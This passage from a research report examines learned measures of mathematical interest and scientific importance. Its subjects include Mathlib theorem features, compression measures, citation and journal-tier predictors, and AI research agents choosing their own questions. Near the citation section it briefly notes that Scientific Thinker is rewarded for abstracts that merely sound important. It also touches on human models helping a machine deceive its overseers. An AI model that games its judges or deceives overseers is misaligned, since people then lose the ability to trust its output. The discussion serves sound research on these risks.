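Lenat, Fajtlowicz and Colton each wrote their own idea of interesting mathematics into their programs. A developer can instead give a machine examples of mathematics that people value and have it learn a measure of interest from them. If the measure captures something about mathematics itself, a science-only AI could use it on subjects that nobody has studied. But the measure may capture only the habits of mathematicians. In that case the machine has learned a small model of humans, and there is less reason to trust the measure outside the mathematics people already know.

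### Evolving a measure

FERMAT, an environment that Tsoukalas and colleagues built on HR's ideas, treats theory building as a decision process. The state is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems produced so far. At each step, an agent can apply one of 13 rules that make new definitions and conjectures, or send a conjecture to an automatic prover. One rule takes the relation "x times z equals y" and produces "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.

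FERMAT's interestingness measure is a short program that scores each item. EvoAbstract, an evolutionary method, finds good programs. In each round, a language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and FERMAT runs an agent with each one. The next round's variations are based on the programs whose agents earn the most reward. Every eight rounds, the language model also adds useful pieces of code from the best programs to a library that later programs can use.

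The agent earns one point for each item it produces from a list that the researchers drew up in advance, and nothing for anything else. The list for number theory has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The list for a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, in this case 27) has 67 items. The scores below are the average number of listed items an agent found in 60 seconds.

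| How the agent scored items | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps (from HR) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Average of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolution without the code library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
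| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolution clearly beat the hand-written measures, especially when the agent started from basic arithmetic. The code library helped much less. EvoAbstract led on only one of the three starting points, and its four runs there varied so much that its lead of 1.6 means little. Even 24 items is only 13 per cent of the list. The best programs scored equality too highly, which produced many redundant statements. By the time an agent discovered prime numbers, its network had usually grown so large that useful ways to build on them were hard to find.

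These scores cannot show that the evolved programs recognise interesting mathematics in general, because the programs were selected to maximise the same score the table reports, which measures how well they rediscover a textbook. Gangloff describes the measure as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what people select. But the exploration was rewarded only when it reached something people had selected, so the textbook list is an implicit human model. Counting construction steps uses no such list and nearly doubled the random score, which is some evidence for a human-free measure, although an introductory textbook tends to start with whatever is easy to define.

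### Mathematicians' choices as data

Gangloff's own study draws directly on what mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Mathlib contains 237,115 human-written theorems, and its contributors leave three kinds of evidence about which ones they value. They mark some as the main results of a file, link some from lists such as "100 theorems", and refer to some by name, as with Fermat's little theorem. These three groups of theorems hardly overlap.

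The study describes each theorem by 15 features that a computer can calculate as soon as the theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, how many layers of earlier results the theorem builds on, and how many areas of mathematics its proof draws on. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights on these features that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest.

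Gangloff measures success by the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen singled-out theorem above a randomly chosen other theorem. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 4, and three others score 7, 3 and 2. The singled-out theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 and 7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Gangloff compares theorems only within the same subfield.

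| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

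The full set of features did better than any single one and at least as well as the language model shown only the statement. When the model also saw the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Gangloff thinks the model has learned which results people teach and treat as landmarks, which nobody could work out from a theorem alone.

Adding later use to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This is encouraging if a machine has to score each theorem as soon as it appears.

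A machine that scores 0.78 is still far from choosing reliably. Mathlib has about 73 unmarked theorems for every marked one. On average, roughly 16 of those 73 would rank above the marked theorem, so a person reading from the top of the machine's list would have to read through many minor lemmas.

### How much taste mathematicians share

Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of choice and compared it with weights fitted to each kind separately. For main results, the shared weights score 0.758 and the separate weights 0.783. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91 per cent of the separate weights' gain over chance. They keep 99 per cent for curated lists and 98 per cent for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to results that have a short statement but a long proof, rest on a deep chain of earlier results, and have a proof that draws on several areas.

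These percentages are slightly inflated, because the shared weights were trained on the choices they were predicting. In a harder test, Gangloff trained the weights on one kind of choice and used them to predict another. Weights trained on named theorems reach 0.706 on main results, about 73 per cent of the signal. So the choices of people doing different jobs still agree a good deal.

Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, so algebraists and probabilists do not seem to value different features. Small differences could be hidden, since each subfield has less data and its weights are therefore noisier. Individual authors do differ slightly. Gangloff split each of 500 prolific authors' papers into halves and found that an author's departures from the common weights were similar in both halves.

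Mathlib's weights also carried over, in part, to two other proof libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which use different logics and have their own contributors. Only five of the features exist in all three libraries, and none of them refers to people. On Metamath's version of the "100 theorems", Mathlib's weights for these features scored 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. On HOL Light's version they scored 0.686, against 0.739 for weights fitted to HOL Light. For Metamath results that have a name but not a person's name, they scored 0.416, which is below chance. Most of those results are elementary rules such as the commutative law, which are very important but do not depend on deep results.

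The features were much weaker predictors in ordinary research papers. Gangloff tried to predict which results were stated in the introductions of 20,144 papers. Features of the proof scored 0.626, and a language model scored 0.669. Part of the difficulty is that informal proofs seldom state everything they depend on.

### Definitions and close variants

AM, HR and FERMAT all spend much of their effort on inventing concepts, and learned measures of interest do badly at judging these. Gangloff repeated the test on Mathlib's 43,306 definitions, trying to predict which ones its contributors list as main definitions. The features available when a definition is first written scored only 0.609, and weights learned from theorems scored 0.522, barely above chance. Later use scored 0.677. How a definition is built also predicted almost nothing about how much people would later use it. Gangloff suggests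 that a machine could keep a new definition provisionally and see what it helps to prove. The machine would still need some other way to decide which definitions to try.

Choosing between versions of the same theorem was also hard. A machine that explores produces many of them, some slightly more general and others slightly weaker. Gangloff had a language model write such variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and kept the ones that an automatic prover could prove. The features ranked the real theorem first in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for a random choice. But most of this advantage came from features that measure how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it helps reveal which one that is. Without those features the figure fell to 33 per cent, and most of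 the remaining advantage came from the way the language model wrote its variants.

This failure matters because the variants are the closest thing in the study to a machine's own output, which no person would have screened. Every theorem in Mathlib is there because somebody thought it worth writing down, so the lemmas compared with the main results had already been screened.

### Compression as a reason for interest

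Gangloff's weights show which features go with interest, but they don't explain why. One proposed explanation is that good mathematics compresses a lot of reasoning into a little space. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, suggest that a desirable body of theorems summarises everything provable. It has a short description, and many provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. This standard makes no reference to people, but it would need some way to weigh the provable statements, since nearly all of them are dull and there is little merit in being close to many dull statements.

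Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, tested a related idea on Mathlib. They compared each item's written length with its length after replacing every definition and earlier result by its contents, down to primitive symbols. Each extra layer of definitions roughly doubles the expanded length, but the written length stays about the same, typically between 50 and 120 tokens (the small units of text that Lean reads). The longest item, fully expanded, would need about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

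They propose two measures of interest:

reductive compression = expanded length of statement and proof ÷ written length of both

deductive compression = written length of proof ÷ written length of statement

Suppose a theorem has a statement of 20 tokens and a proof of 400, and together they expand to 4.2 million symbols. Its reductive compression is 4.2 million ÷ 420, or 10,000, and its deductive compression is 400 ÷ 20, or 20. Deductive compression is essentially the ratio of proof length to statement length that Gangloff tested.

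Both measures have counterexamples. An abbreviation in Mathlib's section on topology takes seven tokens to write and expands to about 10⁴⁸ symbols, so it has enormous reductive compression, but it merely gives a short name to something deep. Deductive compression has a more troublesome flaw, which Aksenov and colleagues point out themselves. The theorem that a formal system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than k symbols can be very short to state even when k is huge, but in any sufficiently rich and consistent system the length of its proof must grow at least as fast as the square root of k. A machine could therefore raise its score without limit by choosing larger values of k, while producing only a series of logical curiosities. Gangloff mentions simpler counterexamples, namely routine calculations with long proofs and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which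 takes a few lines.

Aksenov and colleagues suggest correcting this with a version of PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. An imaginary walker usually moves from a theorem to something its proof uses, and sometimes jumps to an item with high compression. Items score higher the more often the walker visits them, which rewards results that support other valuable results. They had not yet compared any of these measures with human judgements, but Gangloff's results offer a partial comparison. Fully expanded proof size, a close relative of reductive compression, reaches between 0.71 and 0.72 by itself. Ordinary PageRank was among the later-use features that added nothing for theorems, though the version that favours compression might do better.

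The evidence from Mathlib suggests that the mathematics people have made is highly compressible, and Aksenov and colleagues argue from standard assumptions in computer science that most formal mathematics is not. But mathematics can be compressible without being interesting, just as Schmidhuber's curious learner can find regularities that nobody needs. The measures also rely on Mathlib's definitions, which people chose. An agent without them would have to invent its own, which Aksenov and colleagues leave as an open problem.

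### Asking a language model

Many current systems ask a language model what is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) compared 12 models with 111 people. Sixty-three people recruited online rated how interesting problems based on American school competitions were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other 48 were contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students.

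For the online group, the models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. When the team split the people into halves, one half's averages accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as one half of the people predicted the other's. These figures come from only 18 problems, including two controls.

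The models matched the spread of opinion much less well. The team measured, in effect, how many points ratings would have to move on average to turn one group's spread into another's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the people, 12.4 between the people and the closest model, and 21.2 between the people and GPT-5. When the team asked how much various reasons for interest mattered, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers however often they were asked. A system that used one of these models as its judge would follow an average taste and lose the disagreement that, in Hindsight's cases, sometimes kept a good idea from being dropped.

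The contestants most often found a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, or because its solution was elegant or needed no sophisticated techniques. Gangloff's weights instead favour theorems that rest on a deep chain of earlier results. The difference may arise because people enjoy puzzles and keep theorems for different reasons. It still shows that what counts as interesting depends on who is judging and what they want the mathematics for, even among people who are very good at it. The study included no research mathematicians, who might have given other reasons.

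### Does the standard belong to mathematics or to mathematicians?

The standard for interesting mathematics may be partly independent of humans, because a machine can compute the successful features, such as the number of layers beneath a theorem, without knowing anything about people. The same few features are useful in three libraries, and compression may explain why. Any reasoner with limited time and memory, human or not, benefits from a short statement that saves it from repeating a long argument.

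However, people's choices determined the weights. The agreement between libraries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same "100 theorems" list and largely the same theorems named after people. Mathlib's weights therefore often picked out results that the same mathematical culture had already made famous. Gangloff accepts that such agreement shows only that people who share a culture value similar things, and that objectivity is impossible while every judge is a person doing mathematics today. Some of the 15 features also depend on language models trained on human writing. Ranking theorems by how predictable their statements are under such a model puts a listed or named theorem first in about 70 per cent of pairs.

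The features are probably partly independent of humans, but people decided to value them. This may not matter much for a science-only AI. Developers could give it the weights on the five structural features, and it would learn almost nothing about human psychology from five numbers about proof length and depth. Those weights are a much smaller model of humans than a language model's sense of what is interesting.

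The larger difficulty is that these weights apply to theorems that have already been proved, whereas a problem must be chosen before it is solved. A machine choosing a conjecture to attempt has only the statement. In Mathlib, features of the statement alone reach 0.674 for main results, 0.800 for listed theorems and 0.793 for named theorems, though these include the features that rely on language models. In research papers they reach 0.529, hardly better than chance. A machine also learns that a theorem has a depth of 40 layers by doing the work, after it has spent the effort that a good choice of problem was supposed to save.

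Scientists who use mathematics value it for what it lets them model, compute or predict, but none of Gangloff's labels came from them. A rather shallow theorem that makes a fluid simulation run twice as fast would score badly on the shared weights, even if many engineers needed it.

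## Can citation records stand in for a judgement of importance?

The measures learned from Mathlib apply only to mathematics, but publication records exist for every field. When a chemist cites a paper, she leaves evidence that it bore on her own work, and acceptance by a leading journal shows that the editors and referees thought well of it. If enough of these judgements add up to a sound one, a machine could learn from them which problems are important, without anyone having to put into words the standards that Polanyi thought nobody could formulate.

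Citations are only a proxy for importance, since scientists also cite papers to criticise them, out of politeness, or because everyone else does. Even if citations reflect the importance of past work fairly well, they may be a bad guide to new work.

### How a paper collects citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model of citations from three assumptions. Papers that already have many citations attract more, because more scientists see them. Every paper's novelty eventually fades. Papers also differ in fitness, which stands for how new and important other scientists find them. The chance that someone cites a paper at a given time is proportional to

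fitness × citations so far × an ageing factor

where the ageing factor rises after publication and then slowly falls. From this they derived the number of citations a paper will ever receive:

final citations = m(e^λ − 1)

Here m is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30, and λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers. A paper with λ = 1 will receive 30 × (2.718 − 1), or about 51.5 citations. A paper with λ = 2 will receive about 192, because each citation helps bring in others.

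The formula includes neither the journal nor the speed at which citations arrive. To test whether these could be left out, the team took papers with λ close to 1 from Physical Review B, PNAS and Cell, three journals whose papers differ greatly in how many citations they receive early on. The Cell papers led slightly at first, but after twenty years the totals had converged. When the team instead chose papers with equal counts after two years, their totals later diverged. Early counts can also give a misleading picture of whole journals. Between 1996 and 2005, the expected lifetime citations of a typical Cell paper rose from 366 to 573. Over roughly the same period, the journal's impact factor, which covers only recent papers, fell because the citations were arriving later.

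The team also fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Twenty-five years later, 93.5 per cent of the papers had citation counts within the model's predicted range. Three older models greatly underestimated citations for more than half of the papers. The 93.5 per cent figure shows that the model's ranges were realistic, though they may still have been wide.

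This model is little help in choosing a problem, because estimating λ requires several years of citations. Even then, λ does not measure the merit of a discovery. Wang and his co-authors thought novelty and importance depended on too many subjective factors to quantify, so they defined fitness as the scientific community's response. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) adds that decisions to cite also depend on things like the reputation of the cited paper's authors and journal, which a model of this kind cannot describe.

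### DELPHI

James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to identify important papers earlier. Their system, DELPHI, learns from papers in biotechnology journals between 1980 and 2019 and predicts which new ones will reach the top 5 per cent for impact. *Algorithms predict the success of publications*, in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports that DELPHI uses 29 indicators, mainly citation counts and the authors' networks. It measures impact with a version of PageRank that corrects for a paper's age, according to the MIT Media Lab's project page. MIT News quotes a simpler description, that the early spread of ideas shows how likely they are "to go viral".

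In a blinded test on past research, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. But that figure leaves out how many other papers it flagged, and a system that flagged every paper would have found all 20.

Several researchers objected when the work appeared. Horizons quotes Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford, who cited the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Daniel Koch of King's College London said that because DELPHI defines impact mostly by citations, it optimises "scientific self-reference". Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo said she would never want such software to analyse her "clearly Hispanic-sounding female name" in funding decisions.

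Weis and Jacobson wanted to help funders support a wider variety of research. Their example was Alzheimer's disease. By their account, billions of dollars went into drugs aimed at one protein, amyloid beta, while scientists with other explanations struggled to get grants. Citations would probably not have corrected this, because most scientists in the field worked on amyloid and most of its citations would have gone to amyloid papers. A system that learned from those citations might well have recommended more amyloid research. To get variety, a funder would need a separate rule that spreads the money.

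### Predicting which ideas scientists will combine

DELPHI needs a published paper, but a scientist choosing a problem usually wants to know about work that nobody has done. One approach is to treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, extracted more than 64,000 concepts from over 100,000 papers on artificial intelligence and linked any two that appeared in the same paper. In the competition that followed, Science4Cast, programs were given the network up to 2017 and had to estimate how likely each unlinked pair of concepts was to be linked by 2020, as described in one entry, *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022). Krenn and colleagues were surprised that the best methods relied on network statistics that people had carefully chosen, and that methods that learned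 everything from the raw network did worse.

Science4Cast predicts what scientists will work on, whether or not it turns out to matter. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, also tried to predict what will matter. Their system, Impact4Cast, combines a network of concepts from more than 21 million papers with a record of citations. It predicts which pairs of concepts, not yet combined in any paper, will become highly cited. Most experiments gave an AUC (the same measure as Gangloff's AUROC for theorems) above 0.9.

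That is a strong result, but there are an enormous number of pairs to choose from. If one pair in 10,000 mattered (an invented rate), a model with an AUC of 0.9 would still rank about 1,000 unimportant pairs above it on average. A network of concepts also cannot contain an idea that nobody has named yet. More broadly, Khosrowi suspects that systems trained on existing research will be fairly good at combining familiar ideas and much worse at finding new ways to think about a subject.

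### Steering away from what people would do anyway

A system that only predicts what scientists will do next adds little beyond speed. Sourati and Evans (2023) therefore modelled the scientists as well as what they study, in materials science and biomedicine. As Khosrowi describes it, their system represents materials and their properties, the researchers who have worked on each, and the collaborations between those researchers. If a scientist has studied a material and has collaborated with an expert on a certain electrical property, she is quite likely to think of testing the material for that property, and the system can predict that she will.

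Sourati and Evans used the same information to search for hypotheses that were scientifically plausible but that no researcher was well placed to think of. By their account, these "alien" hypotheses did better than published discoveries.

This is promising for a partnership between people and machines, but it requires an explicit model of people, because a system can't avoid the work they would do anyway unless it can predict what that work is. The model's only psychological assumption is that people connect things they or their colleagues know about. Still, it represents individual researchers, which is more than a science-only AI is meant to have. Khosrowi also points out that a discovery isn't necessarily worth making just because nobody would otherwise make it.

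### Training a language model on citations

Two recent projects train language models to judge research from its text. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers that had appeared by the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and roughly the same time, but one had significantly more citations. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward for naming the more cited paper.

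The team tested each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. On 1,000 new pairs from the same period as the training data, training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, it raised the score from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the team had not trained for the task, scored 81.6 per cent on the first test. A good general model can therefore identify the papers scientists cite nearly as well as Scientific Judge can.

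To test whether the skill carries over to new fields, the team trained a separate version only on computer science.

| Field tested | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

Training on computer science papers improved the model's performance on physics, but by less than half as much as training that included physics papers. So some of what makes a paper highly cited is common to several fields, and a good deal is specific to each.

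The model trained on citations in all fields also became better at predicting other signs of approval. For pairs of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, its accuracy at picking the one with better review scores rose from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent. Its accuracy at picking the paper that received more online attention rose from 78.1 to 86.3 per cent. The gains persisted when the two papers in a pair were linked to the same academic or were about very similar topics, so the model probably did not rely only on famous names or popular subjects.

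Tong and his co-authors then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to read a paper's title and abstract and propose several follow-up research ideas, each written as a title and abstract. A small version of Scientific Judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of the others it beat. Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those it produced before training, and rated the new ones better in 81.5 per cent of cases.

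But when the team used an untrained model as the judge, the figure was already 73.0 per cent. The citation data therefore explain only a modest part of the improvement. The experiment shows that Scientific Thinker learned to write proposals that other language models rate as likely to have impact, but nobody carried out the research to test whether it would succeed.

### Training a language model on journals

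Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that citations are the wrong signal. Citations take years to accumulate, depend on the prestige of journals and authors, and aren't available when someone is deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. The researchers used journals' decisions to publish instead. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch that contained its research question and theory but not its methods, results, authors or journal. They then trained language models on a few thousand pitches per field to predict the journal's tier.

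They tested the models on articles published after June 2025. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model in each field scored from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. In management, the team also had people and general language models judge the same 120 pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% |
| Average of 48 journal editors and board members | 36.2% |
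| Majority vote of those experts, without ties | 41.6% |
| Model trained to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Best model trained directly on the tiers | 59.2% |

The experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on exact tiers. The trained models were more confident when they were right. Averaged over the eight fields, the most confident tenth of their predictions were 94.6 per cent correct. The team concludes that a field's records contain its judgement even when no individual can express it, and suggests using such models to sort submissions, not to replace peer review.

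The comparison with experts favours the trained models, because an answer counted as right if it matched the journal's tier. The models had seen thousands of examples of how the team drew the lines between tiers, while the experts judged pitches without the methods and results that editors normally weigh. General models did much better at the simpler task of choosing the better of two pitches. On management pitches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3 per cent of the time, against 84.3 per cent for a trained version of GPT-4.1. Much of what training added may therefore have been knowledge of where the tiers begin and end.

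The models could also have scored well by recognising journals. Every article in a journal has the same tier, so a model that identified the journal from its usual subjects and vocabulary could name the tier without judging the idea. Gong and colleagues reply that the same models would then have beaten chance before this training too, since they had probably already read about which journals are prestigious. But a model can know how journals rank without recognising which journal a pitch came from, and only the training gave it thousands of pitches labelled by tier. A test on journals missing from the training data would be more convincing.

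The skill also transferred poorly. After training on management, GPT-4.1 scored 55.0 per cent in that field but averaged 37.9 per cent in the other seven. The smallest model averaged 32.4 per cent in those fields, about the same as general models without special training. The team has not tested the method in the natural sciences, where journals and replication work differently.

### What the records leave out

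Raw citation counts depend heavily on the field, since some fields have longer reference lists and more authors. Tong's team therefore compared papers only within the same field. This made the comparisons fairer, but it left the 720,341 pairs with no evidence about whether to work on malaria or on magnets, or about Weinberg's hardest question, how to divide money between fields. If the team had paired papers across fields, the model would have learned to favour fields in which authors cite a lot.

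Citation records also miss discoveries that scientists are slow to appreciate. Wang and colleagues found that early citations correlate with later ones for most papers, but not for the papers that eventually receive the most. They explain that the further a discovery departs from current thinking, the longer the community takes to accept it. Their model could not have predicted the surge in citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs, which came four decades after publication, when other scientists began to study networks. Tong's team lists slow recognition as a limit of its own method. A machine that judges importance by citations is most likely to undervalue the discoveries that change a field most.

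Ideas that nobody published leave no record. Khosrowi notes that scientists, funders and journals have already filtered the work these systems learn from. The systems cannot distinguish a question that a scientist dropped for lack of funding from one that occurred to nobody. Gong and colleagues add that a model trained on journals' decisions may inherit their bias towards small advances and dominant theories.

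A system can also predict accurately for reasons unrelated to importance. Two ideas may appear together in a paper because the combination is promising, or because a well-funded laboratory works on both. The system has to account for money, visibility and friendships to predict well, and its score does not show how much each contributes to its accuracy. Khosrowi complains that developers often go from saying what scientists will probably study to recommending that they study it, without an independent standard of what is worth studying.

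### When predictions guide the money

Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, an effect known as performativity. Suppose two topics are equally good, and every paper on either earns ten citations. A predictor scores the first slightly higher, so a funding agency pays for 30 papers on it and 10 on the second. The first topic then gets 300 citations and the second gets 100. The prediction looks correct, and the next predictor, trained on these results, will score the first topic higher by a wider margin.

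Developers normally test these systems on past research, which the predictions could not have influenced. Khosrowi argues that once scientists start to follow the advice, accuracy also measures how closely they follow it. Some may instead avoid recommended topics to escape competition. A system could speed up good work or reveal good work that people had missed, but it could also draw scientists into worthless projects or away from valuable ones. Finding out which has happened would require knowing what scientists would have done without the system. Khosrowi suggests studying this with experiments and simulated communities of researchers.

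Human committees also follow fashion, but Khosrowi argues that automation spreads this bias much more widely. If every funder had relied on the same predictor, the researchers who were doubted in Project Hindsight's cases might have found no funding.

### Is a citation predictor a human model?

A system that predicts citations predicts human behaviour, so it is a human model under this report's definition. How much it reveals about people depends on its design. The formula of Wang and colleagues gives each paper a number for the community's response and contains nothing about anyone's beliefs or feelings. A network of concepts reveals a little more, since it shows which ideas scientists have chosen to combine. Neither would help a machine much in deceiving its overseers.

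The language models that Tong's and Gong's teams trained, however, had learned about people from a vast amount of human writing before they saw any citations or journal tiers. Scientific Thinker also resembles the case that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, in which an AI that designs a transit system has learned what its judges like. Scientific Thinker's training rewards abstracts that a model of scientists' preferences rates highly, so a proposal that only sounds important earns the same reward as one that is important. A reader who sees only the abstract may be unable to tell them apart.

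Even an accurate citation predictor would reflect only what people who publish choose to cite. In the invented example of the parasite that infects ten million people, most citations to research on it come from the laboratories that study it. If there are only ten of these laboratories, the count will be low, and it would stay low even if the parasite infected a hundred million people. People's needs do affect citations indirectly, because governments pay for more research on diseases that worry their voters, and the additional researchers cite one another. But this gives more weight to the needs of countries that can afford research, and new needs take years to affect the counts.

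Citation records may be better suited to judging what Weinberg calls scientific merit. Citations from outside a paper's own field are rough evidence that it helped other sciences, and a machine could count them without knowing anything about human welfare. People could then add their own weights for social merit. Khosrowi considers a similar arrangement, in which people set the values and the machine predicts within them, and doubts that it would always work. Values often change as research proceeds, as when work on machine learning led researchers to worry about fairness. It is also hard to check whether a predictor's built-in values match the ones people chose, and almost no existing systems let users state any.

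Scientists' standards change too. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7 per cent, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 per cent. The older model rated about 50 per cent too many pitches exceptional, which the team attributes to rising competition for places in the best journals. Every few years, a science-only AI that relied on such a predictor would need new records of scientists' choices, and each set would add to its model of scientists.

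## How well do today's AI systems choose their own research questions?

Citation predictors score ideas that someone else has proposed. Since 2024, developers have also built research agents, language models that propose an idea, write the code to test it and write up the result. The agents' choices of what to study are direct evidence about how AI systems choose problems, but in most demonstrations people had made the largest decisions before the agent started.

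### Who decides what

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that descriptions of autonomous research tend to merge: setting the research area, formulating a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report.

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo research group Sakana AI, writes papers on machine learning. Fujimura says that its user specifies the subfield and the system comes up with the idea. The developers of the second version picked its most promising outputs and submitted three papers to a workshop at a leading conference, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, almost a third of human-written papers failed at the same stage, so the threshold was not very high.

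Google's AI co-scientist generates and ranks hypotheses for a research goal that scientists set. People therefore choose the area, and a narrow goal can determine most of the question too.

When people select which outputs to show, readers can't tell how often the system chose a bad question. Fujimura therefore let an agent choose its own question and reported every run.

### Changing a sentence or two

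Fujimura's system is an off-the-shelf coding agent with a long instruction document. Fujimura developed it over 13 runs, rewriting the instructions between runs. In the first run, Fujimura gave the agent no field and no procedure for choosing a question. The agent listed two candidate questions, both mathematical, and picked an exact calculation for a version of the birthday problem, which asks how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday. It finished in about 12 of the 180 minutes it had.

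Later instructions named a field, an audience or a kind of problem, and the candidates changed accordingly. Four of the runs show the range.

| Instruction about the area | Model | Candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-6 Sol | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, for future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
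| Computer science, for people working in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 on computer systems | A method for document retrieval |
| Any field, with a hint towards societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

When given no hint about society, the agent seemed to take some of its topics from its own practical problems. Its instructions limited its storage and computing time, and in the tenth run, 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data.

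Fujimura describes these results as observations, not controlled comparisons, because the model, its environment and other parts of the instructions also changed between runs. The tenth and eleventh runs come closest to a fair test because they used the same model in the same environment. But the eleventh also dropped the restriction to computer science, named a different audience and told the agent not to take topics from its resource limits. Each of these changes might have contributed to the shift to societal problems. There is also some evidence that the wording about the area affects the agent's choices. When Fujimura left it almost unchanged between the ninth and tenth runs, the agent repeated seven of its earlier candidates, although it could not see them.

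### Five runs with nothing left out

For the evaluation, Fujimura used fixed instructions that steered the agent towards applying a recent technology to a societal problem. In five runs the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment, in nine fields from disasters to cultural heritage. It turned one question from each run into a finished paper without research advice from a person. One paper's question was whether yearly satellite data could detect changes in tree cover, and another's was how to sample farmland to estimate changes in the diversity of Swiss crops.

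Two AI models from other developers reviewed each paper twice. Gemini 4 Argon judged all five papers to be of workshop standard, with an average score of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder's average score was 4.1, and it judged the papers clearly of workshop standard in three of its ten reviews and borderline in the other seven. The two models rated the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. Fujimura concludes that the system's weakest point is still choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't fixed by the design.

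These ratings deserve some caution because nobody has calibrated the AI reviewers against human decisions, and the reviewers saw only the finished papers. Fujimura also saw the results of three other runs before deciding to count the pilot as one of the five.

Fujimura says the human set only the area, in one or two sentences, but the agent also followed a procedure of about 2,400 words in which a person had described what a good question looks like. The agent had to list recent technologies, look for fields where they removed an obstacle, and write at least twelve questions. It then had to discard any question whose possible answers would not change anyone's decision, and score the rest for impact, novelty and other qualities.

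The procedure also narrowed the agent's choice in ways Fujimura had not planned. AlphaEarth, a public set of satellite-derived data, was on the agent's list of technologies in all five runs and appeared in four of the five finished studies. The agent needed a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against, and few resources met all those conditions. Human scientists may also favor problems with cheap or accessible evidence, but they do not all start from the same list.

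### Following a question and choosing one

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Wenyu Du and Stephen Chung tested AI agents in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments and read one another's papers. For each of three tasks, Du and Chung gave the agents the main research question and experimental materials from a recent machine-learning paper but withheld its findings. One question was whether an AI agent that had learned a box-pushing game by trial and error had formed internal plans.

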